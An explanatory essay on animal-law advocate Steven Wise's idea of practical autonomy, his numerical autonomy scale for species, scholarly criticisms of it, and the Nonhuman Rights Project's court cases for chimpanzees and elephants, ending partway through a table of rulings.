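# Practical Autonomy in Steven Wise's Rattling the Cage and Drawing the Line

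## What practical autonomy is and why Wise thought it earns legal rights

The American lawyer Steven Wise (1950–2024) used the term "practical autonomy" for a modest level of mental capacity, enough to want things, pursue them on purpose and care about the outcome. Wise held that any being with this capacity, human or not, should have basic legal rights. He practised animal law for more than three decades, taught it at Harvard and other law schools, and founded the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP), which goes to court to win rights for captive chimpanzees and elephants.

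Wise made the case in two books. In *Rattling the Cage* (2000) he argued for the rights of chimpanzees and bonobos, the two apes most closely related to humans. The book began as a 1998 law review article with over 600 footnotes. In a lecture published as *Nonhuman Rights to Personhood* (2013), Wise recalled that nobody read the article. After the book came out, people kept asking him where he would draw the line between animals with rights and those without. He answered in *Drawing the Line* (2002), which considered gorillas, orangutans, elephants, dolphins, parrots and dogs, among others, and introduced the term "practical autonomy".

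### Legal persons and legal things

Lawyers divide the world into persons and things. A legal person is a being or entity that can hold at least one legal right. A legal thing can hold none, and persons hold rights over it. These categories do not follow biology, since a corporation is a legal person and an enslaved human in the United States was a legal thing. Every nonhuman animal was also a legal thing when Wise wrote his books.

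Wise pictured a legal person as an empty "rights container". A court must first decide whether the container exists, then which rights to put in it. He asked for bodily liberty, which protects a being from confinement, and bodily integrity, which protects it from being touched, cut or infected without consent. One of his examples was Jerom, a chimpanzee at the Yerkes primate centre in Atlanta. *Dismantling the Barriers to Legal Rights for Nonhuman Animals* (2001), an address that draws on the first book, describes how researchers infected Jerom with three strains of HIV before he was five and kept him in windowless cells until he died of AIDS at thirteen.

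As a rule, only public prosecutors can enforce existing laws against cruelty, and these laws give the animal no claim of its own. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who reviewed *Rattling the Cage* in *Animal Rights* (2000), still thought them a better tool than legal rights. *The Case AGAINST Recognizing Animals as "Persons" for Legal Purposes*, a Famous Trials web page that pairs quotations from critics with Wise's replies, includes Posner's advice to extend these laws and enforce them vigorously. Wise responded by inviting anyone who shared this view to give up their own legal rights and live under welfare statutes instead.

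### Three elements

In the 2013 lecture Wise gave practical autonomy three elements. The being must:

1. have a mind complex enough to want something;
2. be able to act intentionally to get it;
3. have enough sense of self for it to matter to that being whether it succeeds.

Consciousness is implied, since Wise thought that nothing could be autonomous without it.

Wise's wording of the third element varied. In the lecture, the outcome has to matter to the animal, while in his 2008 essay, *An Argument for the Basic Legal Rights of Farmed Animals*, the animal has to grasp, "even dimly", that the desire and the effort to satisfy it are her own. A hen might mind very much that she cannot reach a nest but have no sense, even a dim one, that the desire is hers. The lecture's wording could therefore include many more animals than the essay's.

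Practical autonomy is a much more modest concept than what Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, meant by autonomy. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, describes autonomy in *Working with and for Animals* (2017) as the capacity to free oneself from the influence of one's religion and culture. A woman who asks whether the faith she grew up in gives her a reason to fast exercises this kind of autonomy, while a toddler who wants a biscuit and drags a chair to the shelf has only practical autonomy.

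Wise uses "self-consciousness" to mean being conscious that one is conscious. Humans seem to develop it at about eighteen months, and researchers look for it in animals with the mirror test, in which a chimpanzee may touch a mark on her own face. A ten-month-old who crawls after a ball and cries when it rolls away is probably not yet self-conscious, but she wants the ball, tries to get it and is upset when she loses it.

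Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is the least demanding criterion. A newborn feels hunger and pain but cannot yet pursue a goal, and Wise scored his own son at around zero at birth on the 0-to-1 autonomy scale he devised.

### The liberty argument

A liberty right is a right one holds because of what one is like, without comparison to anyone else. Wise's argument that some animals should have such rights runs as follows:

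1. Judges treat autonomy as sufficient for a human's basic liberty rights.
2. The autonomy they ask of humans is only practical autonomy.
3. Some nonhuman animals have practical autonomy.
4. So those animals should have basic liberty rights too.

The conclusion also needs the easily missed assumption that autonomy is enough by itself to justify legal rights, and that being human adds nothing to the case for them. Much of the dispute is about this assumption.

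Wise came to the first premise through legal history. He spent six years reading the Boston University library's books, from Hammurabi's code forward, to find out what entitles humans to their basic rights. Courts and treaties repeatedly cited dignity, which he found was based on autonomy. He asked what could be sufficient for those rights if autonomy was not.

One possible basis for rights is being human. Judges who praise autonomy are deciding cases about humans, so their praise cannot show whether autonomy would be enough in a member of another species. Slavery adds to the difficulty because, as Posner's review of *Rattling the Cage* points out, nobody ever doubted that slaves had formidable minds, yet the law treated them as property. In the 2001 address, Wise conceded that being human is what gives humans their basic rights under existing law. He agreed with the Harvard law professor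 Lloyd Weinreb that the law counts all human beings, and only human beings, as persons. But he sided with the philosopher L. W. Sumner on what the law ought to be. Sumner found it inconceivable that the boundary of any right should fall exactly at the boundary of our species.

So the first premise works only as a claim about what would justify basic rights, and Wise gave two reasons to accept it. The first is that rights based on an intuition about who counts last only as long as the intuition does. He wanted a more objective basis, and named Hitler, Stalin, Pol Pot and Mao as men whose intuitions nobody should have had to rely on. The second is a thought experiment in which a band of Neandertals comes down from the mountains of Andalusia tomorrow. They would not be *Homo sapiens*, yet few people would think it acceptable to exhibit them, breed them for food or experiment on them. That is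 a good reason to doubt that only our species can have basic rights. It is weaker evidence that practical autonomy is enough for such rights, because Neandertals made sophisticated tools and probably had some speech, and we may be responding to those traits instead.

Posner and the law professor Richard Epstein deny that human rights rest on mental capacity. In the passages that Famous Trials reprints, Posner says that most people would find it offensive to give a monkey greater rights than a profoundly disabled human because the monkey was shown to have the better mind. He finds it odd to base protection on intelligence, which would give ravens more protection than horses, and adds that a future computer might pass the same test. Epstein argues that the law gives adults with severe mental disabilities extra protection because they are human. Wise replied that the NhRP argues only that autonomy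 should be sufficient for bodily liberty, not that it is required for personhood.

On Wise's account, autonomy is one basis for legal rights, and there may be others. This answers Epstein's example, which shows that humans can have rights without autonomy but leaves open whether autonomy could earn rights for someone else. It does not answer Posner's doubt that autonomy is sufficient, and on that point both sides soon run out of arguments. In a 2001 debate with the philosopher Peter Singer, Posner attributed humans' special status to a moral intuition that lies deeper than reasons and could not be dislodged by them. Wise compared it to the lines that slaveholding societies drew around themselves.

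Wise supported the second premise by pointing to how little is required of humans for basic rights. If these rights required a moral sense or a sense of justice, he said, hundreds of millions of people would lose them. In the 2008 essay he listed three abilities, any one of which he believed nearly every common law judge (a judge who makes law case by case, where no statute settles the matter) would accept as autonomy in a normal human. She can have preferences and act on them, cope with changed circumstances, or make choices, even ones she cannot evaluate well.

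Nussbaum complains that Wise never explains which concept of autonomy he has in mind. She works from *Rattling the Cage* (2000) and *Unlocking the Cage*, a 2016 documentary about the NhRP, and guesses that he means some less demanding form of self-direction, such as the ability to choose among alternatives. Her guess is close to the definition in *Drawing the Line*, so Wise had answered her complaint, at least about what the term means, fifteen years before she made it.

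Her worry about what follows from the term is harder to answer. Wise likened chimpanzees to five-year-old children. We do not let five-year-olds leave home or decide on their own surgery, and Wise himself asked courts only to move badly kept chimpanzees to better places, still under human supervision. If a judge who praises autonomy is thinking of an adult who weighs reasons, then the first two premises use the word in different senses and the argument fails. Wise could fall back on a smaller claim. According to Salon's review, *Rattling the Cage* (2000), he expected apes in America to have only partial rights, much as children do. Partial rights would still have meant a great deal for Jerom, because no researcher may infect a five-year-old with HIV, even though she cannot refuse a vaccination.

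The third premise has met the least resistance, at least for apes. Wise argued that an animal's behaviour is more likely to have mental causes similar to ours the more it resembles our own conscious behaviour and the more recently we shared an ancestor. He granted that nobody can prove that any other being, human or not, is conscious. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about six million years ago, and there is plenty of behavioural evidence. Wild chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, can find individual trees and termite mounds across a range of eight to twenty-four square kilometres. Kanzi, a captive bonobo, could distinguish a request to fetch the ball that was in the bedroom from a request to take a ball there.

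Posner accepted most of this. He doubted that a chimpanzee has the mind of a two- or three-year-old, because children of that age talk so well, but he thought it more likely than not that chimpanzees are conscious. He also credited Wise with considerable evidence that an animal can have a rudimentary sense of self without language. Nussbaum objects to the kind of evidence Wise liked to show. Apes do not sign to each other in the wild, and she calls the sign language in the film "a pet trick". This is a fair criticism of the film, but the premise does not depend on sign language. None of the three elements includes language, and a chimpanzee who walks to a termite mound she remembers already shows desire and purpose.

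### The equality argument

Wise's second argument, based on equality, does not depend on autonomy being sufficient for legal rights. An equality right is a right held because of a relevant similarity to someone who already has it. Courts recognise the basic rights of infants, babies born without major parts of their brains and people in persistent vegetative states. Wise applauded this. But a chimpanzee has far more autonomy than any of them and no rights at all, and he thought that judges who recognise these humans' rights but deny rights to chimpanzees could only be acting from "naked prejudice". In *Rattling the Cage* he claimed bodily liberty and bodily integrity for chimpanzees and bonobos "if humans with similar autonomies are entitled to them".

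Some defenders of the existing line between humans and other animals reply that rights should depend on a being's kind. Because humans normally develop reason and a moral sense, they say, we should treat every human as if she had them. Wise thought this was unfair because it decides how to treat one individual by the qualities of others. He compared it to admitting one person to Harvard because another got straight A's.

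Richard Cupp, a law professor who filed a brief against the NhRP, gives a different reply. He argues that infants and severely impaired adults are other people's children, parents and spouses, so denying them rights would injure their whole community. This reply does rely on a difference unrelated to intelligence, but it does not obviously cover an abandoned baby with no relatives, whom the law protects just as fully. To cover her, Cupp has to say that being human is itself the tie that matters, and Wise wanted someone to justify that claim. Wise acknowledged that any two beings are alike and different in endless ways, so a judge must decide which similarities are relevant. He favoured a standard of equality that rules out classifications based on morally irrelevant traits. The argument depends on whether species is such a trait, as race is, and the standard does not settle that by itself.

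Comparing impaired humans with apes also carries a danger. "If chimpanzees equal human infants, human infants equal chimpanzees," Posner wrote, and a court could in principle restore equality by lowering the infants' legal status. Cupp fears this could happen gradually, as judges who get used to assessing animals by their minds come to assess the weakest humans that way too. Wise answered that nothing of the kind has ever happened, and that no man lost the vote when women got it. Cupp has no case to point to. But women's suffrage is not a close comparison, because it abolished a test for having a right, whereas Wise was asking judges to look closely at how much mental capacity a claimant has.

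### Sufficient but not necessary, and why not sentience

Wise said that practical autonomy is sufficient for legal personhood but not necessary, so a being that lacks it may still qualify on some other ground. He complained that readers kept missing this. If he had made autonomy a requirement, the same impaired humans would defeat the liberty argument.

His earlier writing is less careful. Salzani (2018), in *Sacudiendo la jaula*, a review of the Spanish translation of *Rattling the Cage*, cites a passage where Wise says that many species, including beetles and ants, should not have these rights, and that the wall between persons and things therefore needs rebuilding. Holding only that autonomy is sufficient for rights does not justify excluding beetles without a further argument that they have no other claim to them.

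Sentience is the obvious alternative to autonomy as a ground for personhood, but Wise kept it out of court for a tactical reason. He believed that common law judges would accept autonomy and reject sentience. His 2008 essay reports that the United States slaughtered 10.4 billion land animals in 2007, including 9.4 billion broiler chickens. A judge who freed one chimpanzee because she could suffer would have given all of those animals the same claim, and Wise expected the judge to refuse the chimpanzee to avoid that result. He said lawyers might argue from sentience one day but should not start there.

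Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers, thinks this is the wrong principle to start from. *The Great Ape Project: Not so Great* (2006), on his Abolitionist Approach website, criticizes the Great Ape Project, a 1993 book and declaration that he had signed and came to regret, and a campaign against research on chimpanzees. It does not name Wise, but the position it calls "similar minds" is close to Wise's. Francione argues that personhood requires only sentience. *Only Sentience Matters* (2012), on the same site, says that being clever may matter when we award a scholarship but has no bearing on whether we may use someone as a forced organ donor. He also predicted that the strategy would fail because people will never find an animal's resemblance to us close enough, however strong it is.

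Wise had little reason to disagree with Francione on the moral question, since he set sentience aside because of what judges would accept, not because of what is true. They disagreed about what would follow a first victory. Wise expected a right for chimpanzees to make the next right easier to win, while Francione expected it to entrench the idea that humanlike minds are special and to leave nearly every other animal a thing. When Wise wrote, there was some evidence for each view. Salon's review mentions that New Zealand and Britain banned experiments on great apes in the late 1990s, so likeness to humans had won some protection, contrary to Francione's "never". But the bans covered only great apes, and neither country made them legal persons.

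Nussbaum shares part of Francione's objection, though she does not think sentience is enough either. She calls Wise's method the "So Like Us" approach and says it keeps the old ladder of nature, with humans at the top and a few more species beside them. She argues that animals do not fall on a single scale; many birds, for example, remember distant places far better than we do. She would ask what each kind of animal needs to flourish in its own way, so she wants the law to consider movement, company, play and much else.

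The objection that Wise relies on likeness to humans applies to some parts of his work more than others. None of the three elements of practical autonomy refers to humans. A creature quite unlike us could want things, pursue them and care about the result, and Nussbaum herself says that Wise is right to stress agency and only defines it too narrowly. His method of proof does depend on likeness, because it gives behaviour more weight the closer it is to ours, so a clever animal only distantly related to us will do badly. His equality argument depends on likeness entirely.

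She also says that Wise has nothing to offer pigs and chickens, but he had suggested two approaches in 2008. He wrote that little research existed on the minds of farmed animals, and that they might have all the cognitive characteristics of chimpanzees or none. He suggested applying the precautionary principle and erring on the side of protection where there was some evidence of practical autonomy. He also proposed an alternative, proportional liberties, in which a being with practical autonomy gets full liberty rights and a being that falls short gets a share of them, according to how close it comes.

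Wise took the model from the way courts treat humans with limited mental abilities. A court may give such a person fewer rights. It may give her a narrower right, such as the right to move freely about her home or an institution but not the world at large. Or it may give her part of a complex right, such as a right to bodily integrity that she cannot waive, which means she cannot consent to a risky operation.

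Posner's remark about the oddness of matching rights to intelligence applies more directly here than anywhere else in Wise's work. The human examples also support a stronger conclusion than the one Wise drew. In the last one, the impaired person keeps her full right to bodily integrity and loses only the power to waive it, so everyone else still has the same duty not to cut her. If a court treated a pig the same way, nobody could lawfully slaughter it, which is the kind of result Wise had avoided by leaving sentience out of his legal argument.

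## How the autonomy scale scores a species

Wise decided which species have practical autonomy by giving each one he studied a number from 0 to 1. He took the idea from the zoologist Donald Griffin, whom he called the father of cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds through behaviour. Griffin accepted that nobody can yet know how much a given animal feels, wants, knows or intends, so he proposed expressing the uncertainty as a number (Cupp, *A Dubious Grail*, 2007). The more likely an animal is to have these capacities, the closer its number is to 1. In *Drawing the Line*, Wise turned this into a scale of "autonomy values" and divided it into four classes.

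### The evidence

Self-recognition in a mirror counts most on the scale. The psychologist Gordon Gallup devised the test in 1970. He let chimpanzees get used to mirrors, anaesthetised them and put red marks on their faces. When they woke and saw their reflections, they touched their own faces rather than the glass, which suggests they recognised themselves. According to Famous Trials' *Comparing Species*, Wise thought any species that passes this test should score at least 0.90.

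Wise also looked for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, which children show at about four. If a person playing fetch turns away and the dog drops the ball where she can see it, he may have some theory of mind. Wise also counted the use of symbols. Kanzi the bonobo uses hundreds of abstract signs, and two dolphins in Hawaii, Phoenix and Ake, understood simple sentences made of hand signals and whistles. Other evidence includes solving complex problems, deceiving, pretending and imitating.

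Because Wise gave more weight to the behaviour of our near relatives, the same feat earns a parrot less than an ape.

Seth Stern, who reviewed the book in *Don't slander your parrot* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2002), noticed that Wise sums up an animal's abilities and rates it only in the last couple of paragraphs of each chapter. Apart from the floor of 0.90 for passing the mirror test, the rating seems to be largely Wise's own judgement.

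### The four classes

Animals in Class One score from 0.90 to 1.0. They are self-conscious, have at least some elements of theory of mind, understand symbols and communicate in something like a language. Wise wrote in *A law for the jungle* (2002) that they should have at least the same right to bodily integrity as a three-year-old child, so nobody could experiment on or eat them.

Class Two, from 0.51 to 0.89, contains two groups of species. Scientists know some of these species well and have found no sign of self-consciousness or theory of mind, though the animals may have a simpler consciousness and a primitive sense of self. Scientists have hardly studied the others, but the few known abilities of these species include complex ones. A score of 0.65 might therefore mean a fairly simple mind or a shortage of research.

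Class Three, at exactly 0.50, holds the species we know too little about to place elsewhere, which Wise thought was probably the great majority. Class Four, from 0.49 down to 0, holds those unlikely to have practical autonomy. Wise said they "are not entitled to any legal rights", but added that we still may not treat them however we like, especially if they can feel pain. Some of them could still be entitled to rights under his equality argument.

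### The cut-off at 0.70

An animal can score below 0.90 and still qualify, because Wise applied the precautionary principle. In environmental law, this principle lets a regulator restrict something that may do serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. For Wise, the harm was violating the bodily integrity of a being who turns out to be autonomous. Cupp quotes the rule from *Drawing the Line* that courts should presume any animal "with an autonomy value higher than 0.70" has enough practical autonomy for basic liberty rights.

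The book therefore sets two thresholds, one for animals who clearly qualify and another for those who get the benefit of the doubt. This is probably why Stern reported a threshold of 0.9, while Salon's review, *"Drawing the Line" by Steven M. Wise*, reported 0.70.

| Species | Autonomy value | Class | Basic rights under Wise's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 1.0 | One | Yes |
| Chimpanzee | 0.98 | One | Yes |
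| African grey parrot | 0.78 | Two | Yes, as a precaution |
| African elephant | 0.75 | Two | Yes, as a precaution |
| Dog | 0.68 | Two | No |
| Honeybee | 0.59 | Two | No |

Bonobos, gorillas, orangutans and bottlenose dolphins are also in Class One. Honeybees did better than Wise expected, because they use dances to tell each other where food is. Dogs just miss the cut-off, partly because scientists had done few formal studies of their intelligence. Wise remarked that it would not take much to raise their score to 0.70.

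Wise also wanted to shift the burden of proof, so that anyone who wished to harm a mammal or bird would have to show at trial that the animal lacked practical autonomy. Cupp objects that courts put the burden on the party seeking to change the law, and in practice demand a stronger case when the change would be more disruptive. He adds that a judge would have to consider how the new right would harm other people, such as patients who benefit from research on animals. Wise's rule does state a number, but the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, describes a wider confusion over what the precautionary principle requires when applied to animal minds, including who has to prove what.

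### Alex and the elephants

Alex was an African grey parrot who worked with the scientist Irene Pepperberg for more than thirty years. He had a vocabulary of about a hundred words, could name colours and shapes, counted up to six and kept track of a nut as someone moved it between containers. Wise says that Alex referred to himself, both openly and by implication. Yet Wise kept him out of Class One because Alex had never passed a mirror test, though nobody had given him one.

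Giving Alex a lower score because he has not taken the test may be reasonable if the score describes the state of the evidence. But it means that his 0.78 depends partly on what Pepperberg's research programme tested. If Alex had taken the test and passed, he would have gained at least 0.12 without any change in his mind.

The African elephant in Wise's book is Echo, who lived in the wild. In *Advancing Animal Rights*, the animal rights writer Joan Dunayer (2007) reports that Wise gave Echo a score of 0.75 but would lower all African elephants to 0.68 or less if some captive ones failed the mirror test. Echo would then lose her claim to rights because other elephants failed. Dunayer compares this to failing a whole class because some students failed a test. She also asks how many elephants would have to fail before we could draw a conclusion about the rest, and why captive elephants should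 represent a species that mostly lives free.

In 2006 an Asian elephant passed the mirror self-recognition test. Two others took the same test and did not touch the marks on their heads, and in earlier trials elephants had failed with mirrors that were too small and out of reach of their trunks. An animal can therefore fail because of how it was tested, which supports Dunayer's complaint. Wise later cited the Asian elephant's success as part of his evidence about Class One animals. It is weaker evidence about African elephants, a separate species, and in 2008 Wise still wrote only that they "probably" have practical autonomy or come close to it.

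Wise's view of infants raises a deeper problem with lowering a score after a failed mirror test. He thought that a normal child has enough practical autonomy for basic rights by eight months, about ten months before she becomes self-conscious. An eight-month-old will therefore normally fail the mirror test and still qualify, so failing it should not count for much against an elephant.

### A fish at 0.90

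The minimum score of 0.90 in *Drawing the Line* favoured apes and dolphins, but other animals have reportedly passed the mirror test since. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020) lists chimpanzees, bottlenose dolphins, Asian elephants, magpies and the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish. In a 2019 experiment, researchers put a coloured mark on the throats of some of these fish. Those that could see the mark in a mirror were much more likely to scrape their throats, as if to remove a parasite, than fish with a transparent mark or no mirror.

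If the cleaner wrasse's result counts as a pass, Wise's rule puts the fish in Class One, above Alex, Echo and every dog, and gives it the same protection from being eaten as a three-year-old child. Most people will see this as a reason to doubt the rule.

One could avoid this problem by denying that the fish passed, and Gallup and others have disputed the result. The controls make it unlikely that the fish scraped because the mark itched, since a transparent mark should have itched too. But fish have no hands, so researchers have to infer from scraping what they could see more directly when a chimpanzee touched her face. Cleaner wrasse also eat parasites off other fish, so they may respond to anything that looks like a parasite.

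One can also accept that a fish passed the mirror test but question what this shows. Birch and colleagues distinguish three grades of self-consciousness. The simplest is telling one's own body from the outside world, which any complex animal that moves about needs to do. The next is being aware of one's body as a lasting object, which they think the mirror test plausibly requires. The most demanding is being aware of oneself as the subject of a stream of experiences. Wise took the test as evidence that an animal is conscious of being conscious, which is closer to the third grade, but a fish could recognise its throat in a mirror without that kind of awareness.

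Wise's best answer would be to give up the fixed floor. He already believed that the same behaviour is weaker evidence in a distant relative, and a fixed floor doesn't allow for that. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of species with practical autonomy would pass the mirror test, and that 5 per cent of species without it would also pass. By the ordinary rules of probability, a pass would raise a species that started at 0.50 to 0.94, but one that started at 0.10 only to 0.64. Wise could then call the wrasse's result impressive and still leave the fish below 0.70. But someone would have to choose the starting values, and Wise would have to defend giving fish a low one.

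### Probability or amount

That calculation treats an autonomy value as the probability that a species has practical autonomy. Griffin meant his scale this way, and several of Wise's statements fit this reading. For example, Wise says that Class Four animals are "unlikely" to have practical autonomy and that 0.50 means we do not know enough to say.

Elsewhere Wise used the number for the amount of autonomy an animal has. He said that his son moved from around zero toward 1.0 as his mind developed, and that Class One animals qualify because their autonomy is "so powerful". His 2008 statement that elephants and grey parrots probably have practical autonomy, "or at least come close", refers to both the likelihood of autonomy and its amount. These can vary independently. For example, we might be almost certain that a hen has a little autonomy but quite unsure whether an octopus has a great deal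 or none.

It matters whether Wise meant 0.70 as a probability, because precaution is a response to uncertainty. If he did, we can calculate what the number implies about the two mistakes a court might make, though Wise does not do this calculation himself.

Let *p* be the probability that a species has practical autonomy. A court has a 1 − *p* chance of being wrong if it grants the species rights and a *p* chance of being wrong if it refuses. Granting rights is the better choice when *p* times the harm of wrongly denying them is greater than (1 − *p*) times the harm of wrongly granting them. A cut-off of *t* therefore makes sense only if wrongly granting rights is *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as wrongly denying them.

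| Cut-off | How bad a wrongful grant must be, compared with a wrongful denial |
| --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 9 times as bad |
| 0.70 | 2.3 times as bad |
| 0.50 | Equally bad |
| 0.09 | One tenth as bad |

Wise thought a wrongful denial was much worse than a wrongful grant. He called treating a being with practical autonomy as a thing "the most terrible injustice we can inflict". Anyone who believes this should set the cut-off below 0.50, not at 0.90. The precautionary principle lowers it only to 0.70, which still assumes that a wrongful grant is more than twice as bad as a wrongful denial. A cut-off that matched Wise's view would admit dogs, honeybees and all of Class Three, which he thought contained most animal species.

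The same reading weakens Cupp's objection about the burden of proof. Courts in ordinary civil cases typically require a party to show that something is more likely than not, a probability above 0.50. Even a honeybee at 0.59 would meet that standard. Wise's supposedly cautious rule therefore requires stronger proof for animals than courts usually require from people in civil cases. Cupp could still reply that judges would demand far stronger proof when the result would upset so much of society.

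Wise could reply that wrongly granting rights does great harm, since it could end useful research or close farms for beings with no practical autonomy. But then the cut-off should vary by species and be much lower for chimpanzees than for chickens, because freeing every captive chimpanzee would affect people very little, while freeing every chicken would transform agriculture. He might also say that 0.70 was the lowest cut-off he could expect a judge to accept. According to Cupp, he described his case for Alex as resting on a "moderate reading" of the precautionary principle, which leaves room for a stronger one later. That would fit his reason for keeping sentience out of court, but it would mean that he based 0.70 on a guess about what judges would accept rather than on a finding about animals.

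Wise could instead say that the number measures how much autonomy an animal has, and that 0.70 is enough. The arithmetic above would then no longer apply, but the precautionary principle would no longer explain the cut-off. Class Three would also make no sense, because knowing nothing about an animal's mind is no reason to think it has half of full autonomy.

### False precision and the single scale

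Stern asked why a honeybee deserves 0.59 and not 0.58 or 0.60, and said such exact figures give "a false degree of certainty". Cupp makes the same complaint at more length. Wise calls consciousness the "bedrock" of practical autonomy, yet *Rattling the Cage* introduces its survey of theories of consciousness with the subtitle "Nobody Has a Clue". Cupp thinks that scoring autonomy to two decimal places when consciousness is so poorly understood would give an opposing lawyer something to attack. Dunayer, who wants rights for every sentient animal, agrees with Cupp on this point and says nobody can quantify any animal's autonomy, including a human's.

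If every score could be wrong by 0.10 in either direction, chimpanzees would still be well above 0.70 and honeybees would still be below it, but parrots, elephants and dogs could fall on either side. The precision matters most for dogs, which miss the cutoff by 0.02. Wise could fairly reply that a court has to draw a line somewhere, and that critics can at least see how confident he is from a number, but not from a phrase like "quite intelligent". However, he could have shown his confidence with a range, such as 0.6 to 0.8, and admitted that dogs were too close to the cutoff to classify.

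The scores probably didn't persuade many readers. Salon's reviewer was moved less by them than by the story of Alex calling after his keeper when she left him at the vet's for surgery. Matthew Scully, in a review also titled *Drawing the Line*, warmly supported Wise's case for elephants and other animals without mentioning any scores.

Birch and colleagues have a more basic objection to scales of this kind, though they do not discuss Wise. They argue that animal consciousness varies along at least five dimensions:

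- how much detail an animal perceives, which can differ from one sense to another;
- how finely it weighs good and bad experiences against each other;
- how unified its experience is at any one moment;
- how far its experience connects past, present and future;
- how aware it is of itself.

An animal can be high on one of these and low on another. Elephants probably experience smell much more richly than we do, and sight in less detail. Scrub-jays plan where to store food, but birds lack the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of a mammal's brain, so their experience may be less unified than ours. Birch and colleagues say it barely makes sense to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus, and they would describe each species by a profile instead of a rank.

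The scale is also open to the charge of bias because it puts humans at the top. The Kirkus reviewer of *Drawing the Line* said that Wise's procedure universalises anthropocentrism instead of combating it, and noted that most chapters rely on studies of animals communicating with people. In *Humans and Dolphins*, White (2013) found the same unintended bias in Wise's discussion of dolphins, even though they scored well on his scale.

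If an autonomy value is an amount, the argument from several dimensions is very hard for Wise to answer. He would have to say how much planning makes up for a weak sense of self, and there is no obvious way to decide that. If the value is a probability, he has a good reply. Practical autonomy is a test with three parts, and we can ask how likely a species is to pass it however many ways minds differ. Similarly, a doctor can put a single probability on a diagnosis even though patients with the disease have very different symptoms. But with this reply, Wise would have to give up his proposal of proportional liberties for farmed animals, because it depends on how much autonomy an animal such as a pig has, and a probability doesn't measure that.

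## How far the scale guided the Nonhuman Rights Project's choice of clients

Wise founded the Nonhuman Rights Project in 2007, and on 2 December 2013 it filed its first lawsuits, for four captive chimpanzees in New York. Tommy lived in a cage on a used trailer lot and Kiko lived in a cement storefront. Stony Brook University kept Hercules and Leo for research on how apes came to walk upright. The project later took on Asian and African elephants and seven more chimpanzees as clients. No American court has yet recognised a right to liberty for any of them.

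### Who became a client

Chimpanzees, at 0.98, are near the top of Wise's scale. If the NhRP had worked down from there, its next clients would have been bonobos, gorillas, orangutans or bottlenose dolphins, all in Class One. The African grey parrot, at 0.78, would also have come before the African elephant, at 0.75. Instead the NhRP went to court for African elephants and has never represented a gorilla, a dolphin or a parrot. Asian elephants fit the scale better, because one of them, Happy, had passed the mirror test. Happy lived at the Bronx Zoo and became a client in 2018.

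The scale did not set the order of clients. It may have set a minimum, since every client belongs to a species above Wise's cut-off of 0.70. But anyone looking for the animals with the best-documented minds would have picked from the same small group without it.

The NhRP explained its choice of chimpanzees by the strength of the evidence. A few days after the first filings, its science adviser, the neuroscientist Lori Marino, told a Yale conference that the NhRP had no bias towards chimpanzees, according to a report by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. She called them the "lowest hanging fruit" and said "we've got to go where the evidence is". This reasoning resembles the scale if an autonomy value is a probability, because a species with stronger evidence then scores higher.

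Evidence alone cannot explain why no dolphins were among the clients, though. Marino herself had helped to show in 2001 that dolphins recognise themselves in mirrors. According to Holtum's undergraduate paper on the NhRP's strategy, *The Nonhuman Rights Project*, the group's website also listed dolphins and whales among the animals it meant to begin with.

The most likely obstacle is that an animal can't simply be released, so the NhRP has to name somewhere for it to go. For Kiko, it proposed a Florida sanctuary where chimpanzees live in groups on islands. Elephants had sanctuaries too. A dolphin would need a sheltered stretch of sea with permanent staff, and the United States had no such sanctuary when the NhRP began. Gorillas probably raised a similar problem, since almost all those in the country live in zoos and no established sanctuary existed to take them.

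Parrots have sanctuaries, but the case for their autonomy depended heavily on Alex, who died in 2007. Many Americans also keep parrots at home, so a judge would have had to consider those owners.

### Choosing the state and the judge

Wise put at least as much work into choosing a court as into choosing an animal. In a 2012 lecture on nonhuman personhood, published the next year, he said the NhRP had spent four years comparing the law of all fifty states and the District of Columbia. He had come to think that the law alone would not decide these cases. In 2008, while arguing a case in Vermont about a client's dead cats, he felt that he and the judges were only pretending it would.

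The NhRP therefore studied judges as well. One group of volunteers listed every trait that researchers had linked to how judges rule, such as religion, earlier career and experience with animals. Another worked on algorithms to predict a judge's vote from past opinions. Wise wanted judges who read old cases as statements of broad principles, such as liberty, or who cared most about doing right. He wanted to avoid those who followed precedents as narrow rules or would tell him to take his problem to the legislature.

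Wise's model was Lord Mansfield, the English judge who in 1772 freed James Somerset, an enslaved man held on a ship. Somerset's supporters had used habeas corpus, a writ that makes a jailer justify a detention before a judge. Anyone can ask for the writ on a prisoner's behalf, so it can be used for a prisoner who cannot speak.

The client also had to stay in the state. In December 2015, while an appeal was pending, Stony Brook sent Hercules and Leo back to the research centre in Louisiana that owned them. The New York courts lost jurisdiction and the case ended.

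### Autonomy as evidence

The petitions presented practical autonomy as a set of facts that witnesses could swear to. Primatologists signed affidavits (sworn written statements) describing what chimpanzees can do, and at Yale Marino held up a stack of them as thick as a phone book. The affidavits covered planning, memory of past events, toolmaking, awareness of others and much else. Evidence of planning bears on whether an animal acts intentionally to get what it wants, and evidence of self-recognition on whether it has a sense of self.

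Wise's autonomy scores seem not to have been used in court. Cupp (2016), in *Focusing on Human Responsibility Rather than Legal Personhood for Nonhuman Animals*, quotes the two main briefs for Tommy. The quoted passages credit him with autonomy, self-determination and "dozens of complex cognitive abilities", but give no autonomy value. Judges who describe the petitions likewise mention abilities and affidavits, not numbers. Leaving the scores out was sensible, because no witness could swear to a score of 0.98 the way a primatologist can swear that chimpanzees plan ahead.

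The courts have hardly tested this evidence. In most of the cases, judges decided that an animal could not be a "person" before anyone had to respond to the scientists' evidence. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Michigan Court of Appeals Hears Arguments* (2025) lists six expert declarations in the Michigan case, including one from Jane Goodall, but the trial judge rejected the petition without a hearing. The defeats therefore provide little evidence about whether chimpanzees and elephants are autonomous, and instead concern Wise's other claim, that autonomy is enough for a right to liberty.

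| Court | Date | Clients | Vote against | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York Appellate Division, Albany | December 2014 | Tommy, a chimpanzee | 5–0 | Chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties |
| New York Appellate Division, Rochester | January 2015 | Kiko, a chimpanzee | 5–0 | A move to a sanctuary is not release |
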